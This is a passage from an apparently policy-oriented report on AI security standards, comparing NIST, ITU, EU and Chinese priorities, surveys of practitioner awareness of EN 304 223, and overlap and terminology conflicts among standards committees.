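NIST considered red teaming unready for standardisation in 2024. Gekker's panel ranked it second for cost-effectiveness, but the two were partly judging different things. NIST asked whether a consensus standard could rest on sound science, while the panel was asked how important a specification would be and how much effort it would take. If two laboratories tried out a specification next year, the results could supply some of the evidence that NIST found missing.

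### What has changed since the plan

The latest edition found is Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025), which NIST published in April 2025 with minor editorial updates. In March 2026, NIST still presented the same three tiers in its slides for *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026).

The politics around the tiers changed much more. NIST wrote the plan under an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The 2024 text discusses human rights and the needs of poorer countries at some length. The 2026 slides put American "dominance" in AI first and invite Americans to help form coalitions against "ill-founded work" in standards bodies. So a country's priorities can include projects it wants to stop. The tiers survived the change of administration, which suggests that they rest more on technical judgement than on either administration's aims.

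Meanwhile, work has started on several subjects that NIST had thought less ready. The slides list its contributions to ISO/IEC projects, including:

- two parts on red teaming in the 42119 series on testing AI
- a data schema for reporting AI incidents, numbered 25870, for which NIST provides an editor
- conformity assessment schemes for AI, numbered 42007

The incident schema could provide part of the shared format the retailer needs, but it covers AI incidents in general and may lack some fields a security team would want.

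NIST proposed four topics for its zero drafts, the preliminary texts it gives to standards bodies. By March 2026 it was writing drafts on two of them, testing and documenting datasets and models. It was not writing the one on concepts and terms, even though terminology is in NIST's top tier. That may be sensible, since ISO/IEC are already amending their vocabulary standard to cover generative AI.

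The tiers do not include AI agents as a topic, so NIST's agent initiative of February 2026 added a priority that the plan does not contain. The government's AI Action Plan added another, since NIST's tasks under it include new technical standards for high-security AI data centres (NIST, 2026). Those standards would be relevant to the theft of model weights, which worried Gekker's panel but is not a separate topic in the tiers.

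### The ITU's workshops

*AI Standards for Global Impact* (ITU, 2025) summarises opinions that the ITU collected at its AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2025. At a roundtable, senior officials and executives discussed which AI risks standards should address first. They named the authenticity of information, the security of data throughout its life, and the reliability of AI systems. They also saw an urgent need for standards where AI and cybersecurity overlap.

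The notes from the ITU roundtable list intellectual property, critical infrastructure, cybercrime, autonomous driving and social networks among the priorities for standardisation. They do not record how many people supported each subject or what those people would have postponed to work on it. The notes are useful evidence of what worried the participants, but a committee could not plan its work from them.

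ITU-T's Study Group 17, which handles security, held a narrower workshop at the same summit. It concentrated on AI agents and their digital identities. The keynote used the Cynefin framework, which sorts problems into four kinds, to judge when a subject is ready for standards:

| Kind of problem | What people know | Are standards timely? |
|---|---|---|
| Chaotic | Nobody can see a pattern yet | Premature |
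| Complex | Patterns become clear only afterwards | Somewhat early |
| Complicated | Experts can work out the answer | Yes, as the problem settles into this kind |
| Clear | Everyone knows what works | Yes, and most effective as a problem reaches this stage |

The keynote placed AI agents between chaotic and complex, according to the ITU report. On that view, most standards for agents would have been premature in July 2025. Participants in a session on identity disagreed over the same issue. Some wanted a formal process to start agreeing requirements, while others preferred to let several designs develop side by side, according to the ITU notes.

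The framework is useful for thinking about timing, but it treats agents as one subject. Stolen access tokens are a well-understood problem, and DPoP is an available remedy. Collusion between agents is much closer to the chaotic end. A committee that waited for both problems to settle would needlessly delay standards on token theft.

In November 2025, ITU-T Study Group 17 (SG17) asked the IETF, which develops many internet standards, for comments on the workshop's conclusions. SG17's *LS on SG17 AI For Good AI Security Workshop Report and Presentations* (2025) describes significant growth over two years in the group's projects on AI security and trust. ITU's *Executive Summary* (2025) puts agents first among the hot topics of the group's December meeting. By then, the group was also preparing a technical report on evaluating the security of AI data, models and their environment.

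In June 2026 the ITU meeting report listed a new focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents, with a chair from France's Thales and a vice-chair from China's Huawei. CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents* lists the group's planned output, including common terms, reference architectures, security benchmarks and a roadmap for possible standards. The focus group is a reasonable compromise between the two camps because it can do preparatory work without committing anyone to a final design.

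### The European Union and China

Under the EU's standardisation regulation, the European Commission adopts a work programme every year that sets out its priorities and the standards it intends to request. These priorities have more force than NIST's because a request can lead to a harmonised standard with legal effect. A subject tends to rank higher when a law depends on it.

The Commission hardly ranked subjects within AI. Its 2023 request to CEN and CENELEC covered ten, including cybersecurity, robustness, data quality and conformity assessment, with one deadline for all of them. NIST had put conformity assessment in its second tier because the requirements have to come first. The Commission wanted standards for the requirements and for conformity assessment at the same time, because companies would need both when the AI Act's rules began to apply. JTC 21 therefore had to write methods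 for checking requirements that were still changing.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released a draft plan for AI security standards for comment in January 2025. The plan groups standards by purpose, from common concepts and management to testing and products. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the plan's scope is wider than protection from attack.

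The standards that China finished first are a more concrete guide to its priorities. A compulsory standard on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. Three voluntary national standards followed in November. They cover the security of generative AI services, training data and data annotation (people labelling examples for a model to learn from).

China has also set pass marks of a kind that EN 304 223 lacks. Under TC260's February 2024 basic requirements for generative AI services, at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to test questions must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

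These figures mainly concern forbidden content, including political content. A chatbot could meet all of them and still follow an instruction hidden in a PDF. TC260 could set them early partly because the government had already decided which answers were unacceptable. Nobody has decided how many fraudulent refunds a retailer's customers and shareholders should tolerate.

### Where the lists agree and differ

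The entries for the EU below refer to its AI standardisation request, and those for China mainly to the standards it completed first.

| Subject | Gekker and colleagues | NIST | ITU | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common terms | 9th for cost-effectiveness | Top tier | Planned for agents | No separate subject | In the draft plan |
| Security tests | Red teaming 2nd for cost-effectiveness | Top tier, but red teaming less ready | Evaluation report | Part of robustness and cybersecurity | Pass marks, mainly for content |
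| Training data | Not in either top ten | Top tier | Named at the roundtable | One of ten subjects | Among the first standards |
| AI agents | Permissions 3rd for importance | Separate initiative since 2026 | Leading security topic | No separate subject | Not among the first standards |
| Theft of model weights | Hardware protection 4th and 8th for importance | Data-centre standards | Only as intellectual property | No separate subject | Not among the first standards |
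| Labelling or tracing AI content | Not in either top ten | Top tier | Named at the roundtable | No separate subject | Compulsory standard |

Tests appear in every column even though the groups had different aims and methods, which is fairly strong support for working on tests early. The support is weaker for any particular test. Gekker's panel had attacks by foreign states in mind, while China's published figures mostly measure whether a chatbot says something forbidden, so a committee could meet one of these aims without contributing to the other.

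Governments and the ITU's participants gave training data a prominent place, but neither of the panel's lists has a separate entry for it. This may reflect how Gekker and colleagues divided up the projects, because they included the protection of training data within AI security standards. Counting how many lists mention a subject is therefore a poor way to measure agreement.

The sharpest disagreement is over agents. Gekker's panel considered permissions for agents highly important, yet the project's cost-effectiveness score was among the lowest published. The ITU's keynote speaker considered the whole subject unsettled, and the EU made its request before most of the products existed. Delay causes problems here that it would not cause for, say, a standard on explaining a model's output. ITU's *Why standards are key to agentic AI security and digital IDs* names prompt injection and identity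 spoofing among the main risks as agents enter finance and healthcare, and companies that deploy agents now are choosing their own ways to identify them. Those companies may have to rebuild their systems if a committee standardises the wrong design in 2027, or replace several incompatible designs if it waits until 2030.

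## How far practitioners know the standards

Before a committee starts on another test or reporting format, it makes sense to ask whether engineers know the existing standards. If they don't, publicity or training might improve security more than a new document would. Engineers will use a standard only if they have heard of it, have read it, can apply it and have a reason to, and each of these conditions needs different evidence.

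| Condition | A good way to measure it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Having heard of it | Ask people to name the standards they know | One small survey on EN 304 223 and larger ones on related documents |
| Having read it | Ask what the standard requires | Security companies' descriptions of their own knowledge |
| Being able to apply it | Give people a system to secure and watch what they do | Interviews, and a survey about training |
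| Having a reason to | Compare firms before and after a new law or contract term | Mostly opinions about what would help |

### Companies that sell AI security

The most direct evidence comes from DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market*, published in July 2026. Pye Tait Consulting, a research company working for DSIT, questioned 50 providers of AI security services between 26 November 2025 and 30 January 2026.

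| Answer | UK code of practice | Global standard (EN 304 223) |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of it | 92% | 86% |
| Knew it in detail | 48% | 45% |
| Referred to it when creating or selling services | 50% | 48% |
| Referred to it when dealing with clients | 16% | 14% |

These figures suggest that ignorance of the standards is not a serious problem among the respondents, who all sell AI security. Their customers pay them partly for knowing the standards, so awareness is probably lower among other practitioners.

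The interviewers also named each document before asking whether respondents had heard of it, which makes it easy to say yes. DSIT described the answers in the third row as unprompted because that question came earlier in the interview, but some respondents may have seen the names when they were invited to take part. DSIT's *Research on mapping the AI and software cyber security services market* mentioned the global standard and said the survey would assess awareness of codes and standards. techUK's *Are you a cyber security company providing products or services* also mentioned the standard, and *New DSIT survey on AI and software cyber security* gave its number. Pye Tait acknowledged that companies might also give flattering answers to a government client.

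ETSI announced the European standard only in January 2026, near the end of the survey, so respondents who said they knew it in detail may have been thinking of the earlier technical specification or the UK code, which have the same principles. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of how many had noticed the new European standard, even if they did know its content.

The small sample matters less because DSIT had counted only 111 such companies in the UK. If Pye Tait had picked 50 of them at random, the figure of 45% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. But companies chose whether to answer, and those that follow government policy were probably keener to do so. If none of the other 61 companies had heard of the standard, awareness across all 111 would be 39% instead of 86%. The true figure is probably well above 39%, but it cannot be estimated reliably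 from the survey.

Neither price nor length can explain the drop from 86% to 45%, because EN 304 223 is free and short. Even the 45% is the companies' own assessment, as nobody tested whether they could say what the standard requires. Only about seven of the 50 companies used the standard with clients, so a business that buys advice from one of the 50 may never hear of it.

### Companies that build or use AI

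The best available comparison for ordinary businesses is awareness of a sister document, the UK's Software Security Code of Practice. Pye Tait also questioned 200 software security providers, and 81% had heard of that code. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 22% of a random sample of 2,112 UK businesses had. The gap in awareness between companies that sell AI security and those that need it could be as wide. But the software code is meant for organisations that develop or sell software, and most businesses do neither, so awareness among software developers may be higher than 22%.

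Even the 22% recognition figure for the software code may be too high. The code was just a few months old, yet only 17% of businesses recognised Cyber Essentials, a much older government-backed certification scheme for basic security. Among businesses with fewer than ten employees, 21% recognised the code and 14% the scheme. Large businesses showed the more plausible order, with 51% recognising the code and 64% the scheme. Some small firms probably said yes because the name sounded familiar, which is a reason to be wary of prompted answers in general.

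When DSIT asked businesses where they had looked for security advice, only 1% named the National Cyber Security Centre, while 27% named an outside consultant or IT provider. Among the AI security providers, 58% used the Centre's guidance. Security companies could therefore spread knowledge of the standards quite effectively by mentioning them to clients more often.

About 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and 24% of those, or roughly 7% of all businesses, had security practices for its risks. A firm can protect its AI without knowing any standard, but so few firms have such practices that widespread use of a standard is unlikely.

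The earlier *AI Cyber Security Survey* (DSIT, 2024) is based on interviews in January and February 2024 with 350 businesses that used AI or planned to. Of the 239 that already used AI, 40% had security practices specific to AI, 47% had none and 13% were unsure. Among the firms that had such practices or intended to, 29% could not say what they were or would be. The most common answer was "firewalls for AI", which suggests that some respondents were thinking of ordinary network security.

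The drop from 40% to 24% in the share of firms with AI-specific practices may reflect differences between the two surveys. The earlier one deliberately included more medium and large firms, and the later figure covers firms that were only considering AI. The 2024 survey also took place before the UK code and the ETSI standard existed, so it could not measure awareness of either. On general standards, it found that about 18% of firms followed the ISO 27000 family and 14% followed a NIST standard, while 26% followed none of the standards and schemes on the list.

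There is even less evidence on AI developers. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), a study of readiness for the EU's AI Act, surveyed only 15 professionals, a third of them in research. There seems to be no large survey of whether AI developers know EN 304 223.

A newer and larger survey of IT and security staff, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), reported answers from 536 people around the world whose organisations were using AI or planning to. Of these, 54% said there were no established frameworks for auditing AI, about the same as the 52% a year earlier. Yet ISO/IEC 42001 already covers AI management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers those who audit them.

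Some of the 54% may not know these standards, which would then need more publicity. Others may know them but want a framework for auditing the AI models themselves, which would require a new standard. The survey cannot distinguish the two groups because it did not name the existing frameworks and ask respondents what is wrong with them.

Bromiley also found that 50% of senior security leaders said their organisation had a formal AI risk programme, compared with 36% of other staff. The two groups did not necessarily work for the same organisations, and only 57 leaders took part, so chance could explain much of the gap. If the gap is real, some managers are adopting programmes their engineers do not know about, and asking a manager about a standard would not show whether the people building the system know it.

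### Being able to apply a standard

Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations for *European AI Standards*, ranging from 5 to 4,000 employees and including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Many companies did not know which evidence would count as compliance, especially for robustness and bias. One manufacturer could easily document how it had developed its system but was unsure which methods of validating the system's performance would be acceptable. Lack of awareness was a lesser problem, and some growing start-ups had been preparing for the AI Act's standards since mid-2023.

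These standards were still drafts, so publicising them would not have helped much. The manufacturer needed an agreed test, which EN 304 223 also lacks.

Most of the companies thought complying with a single standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001, typically takes 12 months, even with outside help. AI providers expected to spend about 100,000 euros a year on compliance staff, plus 10–20% of the founders' or managers' time. This would be a far greater burden for a start-up with 15 employees than for a company with 4,000.

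These interviews covered all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so the reported costs include more than security. Companies that face new rules have a reason to emphasise the burden. Kilian also runs CertifAI, an AI testing company where Ebel works, and companies that find compliance difficult are potential customers. The reported uncertainty about evidence is more credible than the exact costs, because the standards were unfinished.

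Skills are another obstacle. At a meeting on government software supply chains, reported in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), participants wondered whether the data scientists who build many AI systems had received any security training. The evidence about programmers in general is better. Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026), in *Software security is your highest priority. Do your developers know that?*, analysed answers from 962 developers in a worldwide survey that closed in January 2022. Just over 60% had never been offered training in software security or privacy. Only 36 described training that was both relevant to their work and held at least monthly, although many of those who had been trained did not describe their training.

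The survey is nearly five years old and drew its respondents mainly from programming experts' online followers, so the percentages may not hold for today's AI developers. But someone with no security training would struggle to apply a security standard, even after reading it.

Worked examples would probably help more than another list of principles. In DSIT's interviews, small businesses asked for simple, step-by-step guides, and some AI security providers told Pye Tait that the UK code was too general to implement directly. ETSI's guide to its requirements includes a chatbot scenario and is closer to what they want. OECD's *Making digital regulation work* noted that smaller firms may also lack the money to buy and interpret every standard. Overlapping documents make it harder to know which one to start with.

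### Having a reason to follow it

Among businesses that recalled seeing government security guidance, 46% told DSIT they had done nothing in response, up from 39% a year earlier, while 38% had changed something. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which follows medium and large businesses and high-income charities over several years, helps explain why organisations act. News of attacks elsewhere often led to extra checks or more security funding, but some organisations decided their systems were already secure enough. Those that had suffered an incident with real consequences were more likely to improve their basic controls, but minor incidents made no clear difference.

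Customer demand can give companies a reason to follow a standard before they suffer a serious attack. In DSIT's survey, 71% of providers chose a substantial increase in client demand as non-financial support that would encourage them to offer more AI security services, and 51% chose legislation. These answers are about selling services rather than following EN 304 223, and the providers would profit from both changes. Still, the survey of early 2024 also suggests that demand is weak, since 39% of businesses expected no particular security features from AI suppliers and another 33% were unsure.

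Experiments suggest that asking programmers for secure code can make them much more likely to write it. Ryan and colleagues described laboratory studies in which Naiakshina and colleagues had programmers write code to store passwords. Asking for secure code multiplied the odds of getting it by up to 30. If one programmer in ten would have stored the passwords securely anyway, a 30-fold increase in the odds would raise the share to about 77%. Freelancers who thought they were working on a real product were more than three times as likely to produce a secure solution when asked. These were short, artificial tasks, and storing a password is much easier than defending a chatbot. Even so, a retailer may get a more secure product by writing two or three of ETSI's provisions into a contract than by sending its supplier a link to the standard.

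Some security providers suggested that buyers should require the UK code in procurement, as they do with Cyber Essentials, or that insurers should demand certain protections. Use of a security standard can grow quickly. In UK government surveys, the share of medium and large businesses that said they followed Cyber Essentials rose from 23% to 30% in a year, although the cause was not established.

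Regulation can be a stronger driver of AI governance than internal risk management, but it is not yet the main one. In Bromiley's survey, 43% said their primary driver was managing their own risks, and only 24% named regulatory requirements. Bromiley warned that internal programmes are easier to put aside when other work becomes urgent. The balance may change in Europe once the high-risk rules apply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a product that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to conform, so the authorities must prove that it does not. European companies may therefore put CEN and CENELEC's forthcoming cybersecurity standard ahead of EN 304 223.

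A law can also affect companies outside its scope. Kilian and colleagues expected many providers of lower-risk AI to follow the standards for high-risk systems voluntarily, to reassure customers and reduce their liability. They also warned that costs that might be reasonable for providers of high-risk systems could be excessive for these companies.

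## Overlapping work across committees

A company that wants to follow a standard on AI security has many to choose from. In *ETSI AI Security Technical Committee (SAI) Work Items 001 and 002* (February 2024), Rutkowski counted more than 40 forums that develop techniques, standards or working practices for AI, and more than 22 developer forums that affect its security. ETSI's draft catalogue of these forums, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI_TC); Global Ecosystem* (2024), notes that "insularity among these bodies is common".

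### Who does what

The table covers ten bodies. IEEE is a professional association of engineers that also publishes standards, and OWASP is a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group hosted by the consortium OASIS.

| Body | Main subject | Work related to AI security |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC committee SC 27 | Information security | ISO/IEC 27001 and 27090, drafts on evaluating AI |
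| ISO/IEC committee SC 42 | AI | ISO/IEC 42001, the 24029 series on robustness, AI vocabulary |
| CEN-CENELEC committee JTC 13 | Cybersecurity | General standards for the Cyber Resilience Act |
| CEN-CENELEC committee JTC 21 | AI | prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard for the AI Act |
| ETSI committee TC SAI | Security of AI | EN 304 223 and its guide |
| ITU-T Study Group 17 | Security | Identity and trust for AI agents |
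| IETF | Internet protocols | OAuth 2.0 and other protocols that agents can use to prove who they are |
| IEEE | Electrical and computer engineering | IEEE 7000, on building ethical considerations into software |
| OWASP | Software security | Lists of the main risks, a crosswalk, an online guide |
| CoSAI | AI security | Guidance on agent identity and supply chains |

SC 27 is much larger than JTC 21. It has 55 participating countries, more than 2,000 registered experts and 69 standards in development, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026). JTC 21 had about 200 experts from about 25 countries in May 2025, according to *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context* by the committee's chair, Hallensleben (2025). One of JTC 21's five working groups deals with cybersecurity.

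### Why AI security has several homes

SC 27 has existed since 1990 and has taken on new technologies as they appeared, including cloud computing, biometrics and AI. SC 42 first met in April 2018, to serve as the focus of ISO/IEC's AI programme and guide other committees that work on AI (ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024)). The same split between security and AI committees developed in Europe. CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 13 in November 2017, which according to its business plan intends to become the European "focal point" for cybersecurity (CEN-CENELEC), and added JTC 21 for AI in 2021. AI security falls within the remit of all four committees.

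SC 42 and SC 27 also approach the same problem differently. If someone alters an X-ray so that a hospital's software misreads it, a machine-learning engineer sees a model that lacks robustness, while a security specialist sees an attack. SC 42 wrote the 24029 series to address robustness, and SC 27's working group on security controls wrote ISO/IEC 27090 to address attacks, though the hospital needs help with both.

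ETSI created a committee, TC SAI, to deal with this overlap, and it first met in December 2023. *A view from ETSI TC SAI*, by the committee's chair (Cadzow, 2025), describes it as a bridge between ETSI's many groups on AI and on cybersecurity. This probably makes coordination easier within ETSI, but it gives everyone else another committee to follow.

### Duplicated projects and neglected topics

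Incident reporting is one example of duplicated work. ISO/IEC are working on a data schema for AI incidents, while ETSI has its own project, the AI Common Incident Expression, which combines a reporting format with a system for scoring incidents, according to Cadzow. If both succeed, the online retailer with the refund assistant may have to report one wrongful refund in two formats. Software could convert one report into the other format by matching field names, but it could not add information that the original form had no field for.

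Work on testing overlaps even more. SC 27's working group on security evaluation has two AI projects, listed in its *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, 2026). Project 25959 applies "attack potential" to deep learning. This established method rates an attack by what it requires of the attacker, such as time, expertise and equipment. Project 26160 extends ISO/IEC 15408, which laboratories use to evaluate security products, to AI functions. SC 42 is working on red teaming in the 42119 series, and ETSI has a report on security testing and plans a specification for assessing conformity to EN 304 223.

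These projects could complement each other. A laboratory might use the 42119 series to plan its attacks, 25959 to rate their difficulty and 15408 to report the result. That will work only if all three describe attackers in compatible terms.

Neglected topics are harder to document, because committees rarely record what they decided to leave to others. The theft of model weights is a plausible example, since a security committee can treat weights as files that ordinary access controls already protect, while an AI committee can leave theft to information security. This may be one reason no international standard sets out controls for each security level, although the secrecy around serious attacks explains this at least as well.

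Other gaps occur where two standards meet. JTC 21's draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other documents. The most important control, the cap on the retailer's automatic refunds, is a few lines of ordinary code in the payment system, so an AI assessor may consider it outside the assessment. An assessor of the payment system may not realise that a chatbot can request refunds. Both could do a competent job without checking the cap.

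### One attack in three documents

Committees that work separately also define terms differently. ETSI defines data poisoning in EN 304 223 as a type of adversarial attack that introduces malicious data into training datasets. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), JTC 21's draft has narrower categories: "data poisoning" for manipulation of the training dataset, "model poisoning" for manipulation of pre-trained components, and "adversarial examples" for misleading inputs. OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for language model applications, reproduced in Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot*, has a single entry for "data and model poisoning".

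| What the attacker does | EN 304 223 | JTC 21's draft | OWASP's 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds malicious records to training data | Data poisoning, a type of adversarial attack | Data poisoning | Data and model poisoning |
| Deletes useful records from training data | Outside the literal definition of data poisoning | Data poisoning | Probably data and model poisoning |
| Plants a back door in a model that others will adapt | No defined term | Model poisoning | Data and model poisoning, or supply chain |
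| Alters an input to mislead the finished model | Adversarial attack | Adversarial example | Prompt injection, if the input contains instructions |

Suppose the retailer adapts a free model that contains a back door, and an insurer asks whether it has suffered data poisoning. The retailer could truthfully answer no under ETSI's or JTC 21's definition, but would probably answer yes under OWASP's list. A survey that added up such answers would produce a meaningless total.

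The mismatch affects terminology more than protection. The supply-chain requirements in EN 304 223 apply to the model with the back door, whatever the attack is called. An engineer who reads all three documents will probably work out what each term means. The problem is worse for people who see only the term, such as a buyer comparing two certificates or an official sorting incident reports.

ETSI's draft catalogue lists nine competing definitions of "AI", from sources including Google, Alibaba and the OECD. ISO/IEC defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs for human-defined objectives, and this definition also appears in EN 304 223 and an ITU-T document. But the EU's AI Act also requires that the system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. A program that recommends refunds by following rules an employee wrote could therefore fit the ISO/IEC definition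 but fall outside the Act.

Standards bodies are producing more vocabularies. SC 27 has an advisory group on terminology, ETSI published a separate set of AI threat definitions in March 2025, and JTC 13 has drafted a vocabulary for the Cyber Resilience Act (iTeh's *prEN 40000-1-1*). Cadzow described ETSI's definitions as aligned with those of CEN and ISO, which should limit conflicts between them.

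### Liaisons and joint working groups

Coordinating ten bodies takes a good deal of work because they form 45 pairs. The most common tool is the liaison, a formal link that lets one body read and comment on another's documents. ISO grants outside organisations three categories of liaison. Category A organisations contribute to a committee's work as a whole, category B organisations observe to stay informed, and category C organisations take part in a single working group.

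ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2021) requires ISO/IEC committees in related fields to maintain liaisons with each other. The joint committee on information technology and its subcommittees have more than 400 liaisons, 85 of them at SC 27 (ISO/IEC JTC 1). SC 27 and SC 42 can read each other's documents, and both have links with ETSI, IEEE and the ITU. Links with industry groups are less consistent. OWASP and OASIS work with SC 27 at working-group level but are not on ISO's list for SC 42, and the IETF is on neither committee's list.

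Two committees can share information through a liaison, but neither can use it to stop a project or take it over. A liaison also works only if the committees use it. At its March 2026 meeting, SC 27's working group on security evaluation decided to send six liaison statements. The recipients included ITU-T Study Group 17, an ETSI group on quantum cryptography and the ISO/IEC committee on office equipment. None went to SC 42, although the working group had two AI projects under way (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3). This is only weak evidence of poor contact, because SC 27 may have contacted SC 42 in some other way and some experts may attend both committees.

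Joint working groups go further, because experts from two committees write one text together. SC 42 has formed joint groups with the committees on software engineering, health informatics, language and conformity assessment. SC 27 lists joint groups on blockchain and biometrics. SC 42 and SC 27 have no joint group with each other, even though AI security is the obvious subject for one.

SC 42 and SC 27 have tried a looser arrangement than a joint group. In October 2019, SC 42 set up a temporary group to collaborate with SC 27. It had renewed the group five times by April 2023, when the group's purpose was to support an "enhanced liaison" (ISO/IEC JTC 1). The repeated renewals suggest that the need was lasting. A joint group would also have drawbacks, since both committees would have to approve its work and a disagreement in either could delay the text.

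Their parent committee could instead choose one committee to lead the shared work. At its 2026 meeting in São Paulo, it assigned work on resource-efficient software to the committee on sustainability. That committee must work closely with SC 42 and the software engineering committee and report on progress during the year. The parent committee also set up a group to propose how to identify committees that serve many others (ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026)). AI security would benefit from both ideas. Since October 2026, a single edition of the ISO/IEC Directives has replaced several sets of supplementary rules, which makes joint work simpler but does not change the overlapping mandates.

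### Agreements between international and European bodies

CEN adopts ISO standards under the Vienna Agreement, and CENELEC adopts IEC standards under the Frankfurt Agreement. The European and international bodies can also develop a standard together, with one side leading the drafting and members of both voting on the same text in parallel. In October 2022, SC 42 set up a group to look for JTC 21 projects suited to joint development.

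The agreements work well when both sides want the same text. But Europe needs wording that fits the AI Act, and the European Commission had already ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 as the basis for one of the standards. The agreements also do not coordinate the work of ETSI, ITU-T or the industry groups.

ETSI contributes to JTC 21 under a separate arrangement called "Mode 4", according to Hallensleben. Under Mode 4, one organisation leads, and delegates from the other can join the discussion but normally cannot vote. JTC 21's cybersecurity group also works with JTC 13 and ENISA, so the relevant experts can at least meet. But the Commission did not ask ETSI to write standards for the AI Act, so ETSI's influence depends on how much of its advice JTC 21 accepts.

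Cadzow reported that ETSI had compared its own work with the Act and found that it matched most of the requirements. ETSI had some interest in finding a match, and requirements on the same subject may not be equally strict. A company that already follows EN 304 223 will still need to compare it with JTC 21's standard provision by provision.

National bodies may soon have to publish two European standards that conflict with each other, because their duty to withdraw conflicting standards covers only national ones. A German software company could therefore buy two valid German editions that use the term "data poisoning" differently.

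Work on the Cyber Resilience Act has a clearer division of labour. In the CEN-CENELEC work programme, an ETSI group is responsible for browsers, with a JTC 13 group as its partner, and a CEN committee is responsible for identity management systems, with an ETSI committee as its partner. The JTC 13 group also helps keep the general standards consistent with those for particular products, according to iTeh's *Special Working Group on Cyber Resilience Act*. A similar list for AI security could name one leader for incident reports and another for red teaming.

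The keynote at the ITU's July 2025 workshop on AI security included a more ambitious call for a shared model of AI agents, comparable to the OSI model of the 1980s, which divides computer networking into layers (ITU). Committees could then divide the work by layer. OSI is a mixed precedent, because engineers still use its layers to explain networks, but the internet runs on protocols that were developed elsewhere.

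### Catalogues and crosswalks

Until committees coordinate better, other people can make their output easier to search by cataloguing documents from many bodies in one place. For example, the online repository StandICT.eu has an entry for JTC 21's cybersecurity draft, and a fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists ISO and ETSI documents on AI together.

The retailer can use a catalogue to find out which documents exist, who wrote them and roughly what they cover, but not whether they would help to secure a refund assistant. Catalogues also need constant maintenance. The Luxembourg fact sheet lists ETSI's specification for AI computing platforms twice. ETSI updates its own catalogue at every meeting of TC SAI, which is a sensible way to keep up with so many bodies.

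A crosswalk goes into more detail by matching the contents of documents. The largest for generative AI is probably the OWASP Gen AI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, published on 1 September 2026. It maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the AI Act and documents from NIST and ISO. An earlier version from April, OWASP's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, covered 17 frameworks.

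OWASP compares its set of vulnerabilities with each of the 25 frameworks, which takes 25 comparisons instead of the 300 needed to compare every pair of frameworks. A security manager who uses a NIST catalogue can look up prompt injection and find the NIST controls that address it. If a customer asks about an ISO standard, the manager can find the corresponding ISO controls without starting again. Where a framework has no control for a vulnerability, there may be a gap.

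Two controls that match the same vulnerability may be very different. One framework might require developers to test for hidden instructions before every release, while another might advise them to warn staff about the danger. The crosswalk would match both to prompt injection, but a company that had only warned its staff would fall far short of the testing requirement. The crosswalk would be more useful if it also recorded whether each control is a requirement or a recommendation, and whether it covers the vulnerability fully or in part.

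The wording of the vulnerabilities also affects which gaps the crosswalk shows. If it treats data and model poisoning as one vulnerability, as OWASP's 2025 list does, a framework that deals only with poisoned data could appear to cover altered models too, hiding a real gap. The crosswalk could also show a gap that doesn't exist if a framework covers an attack under a name that the person doing the matching doesn't recognise.

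Matching 51 vulnerabilities against 25 frameworks means judging 1,275 pairs. If reviewers got 5% of them wrong, the crosswalk would contain about 64 errors. OWASP could estimate the actual error rate by having two people match a random sample independently and publishing how often they agreed. Users can also report mistakes because the crosswalk is open source, but it will still need regular updates as frameworks change.

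Even a perfect crosswalk could not show that a control works, that a company has applied it properly or that a court would accept it as compliance with the AI Act. It also cannot identify risks missing from OWASP's own lists. The retailer could use it to decide what to read, but should not present the matches to a customer as evidence of security.

### The case for several bodies

The clearest advantage of having several bodies is speed. TC SAI had issued 16 publications by May 2025, about 18 months after its first meeting, while ISO/IEC 27090 took four years. The comparison is somewhat skewed in ETSI's favour, because many of the 16 were technical reports and TC SAI had taken over the work programme of an earlier group. OWASP can move faster still, because it continuously updates its *AI Exchange*, an online guide by more than 70 experts, and can cover a new attack without waiting for a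 vote.

Competition also puts pressure on slower organisations. In its draft business plan, ISO/IEC JTC 1 acknowledged that many new information technology standards start in industry consortia, partly because people see consortia as easier and faster to work with. It has responded by letting 18 approved organisations submit finished specifications for adoption as ISO/IEC standards. The consortium behind the main web standards has used this route several times. The process allows a small group to write a specification and companies to test it before countries vote on it.

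Different users also need different documents. A programmer fixing a chatbot will get more from OWASP guidance than from a management standard. An auditor needs requirements to check, and a supplier of hiring software in the EU will want the harmonised standard. A single document for all three would probably be too long for the programmer and too vague for the auditor.

Complaints about overlap come mainly from people who have to follow all this work. The ITU described its workshop as a step towards consolidation that would reduce losses from "redundant endeavours". At a workshop in April 2025, participants wanted NIST's Cyber AI Profile to reduce redundancy across frameworks, and some suggested mapping it to ISO/IEC 27090 (NIST's *Reflections from the First Cyber AI Profile Workshop*). At a Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law workshop on the UK code of practice, participants complained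 of "consultation fatigue" and an overwhelming number of simultaneous initiatives. They wanted more notice and a clearer idea of how their comments would be used.

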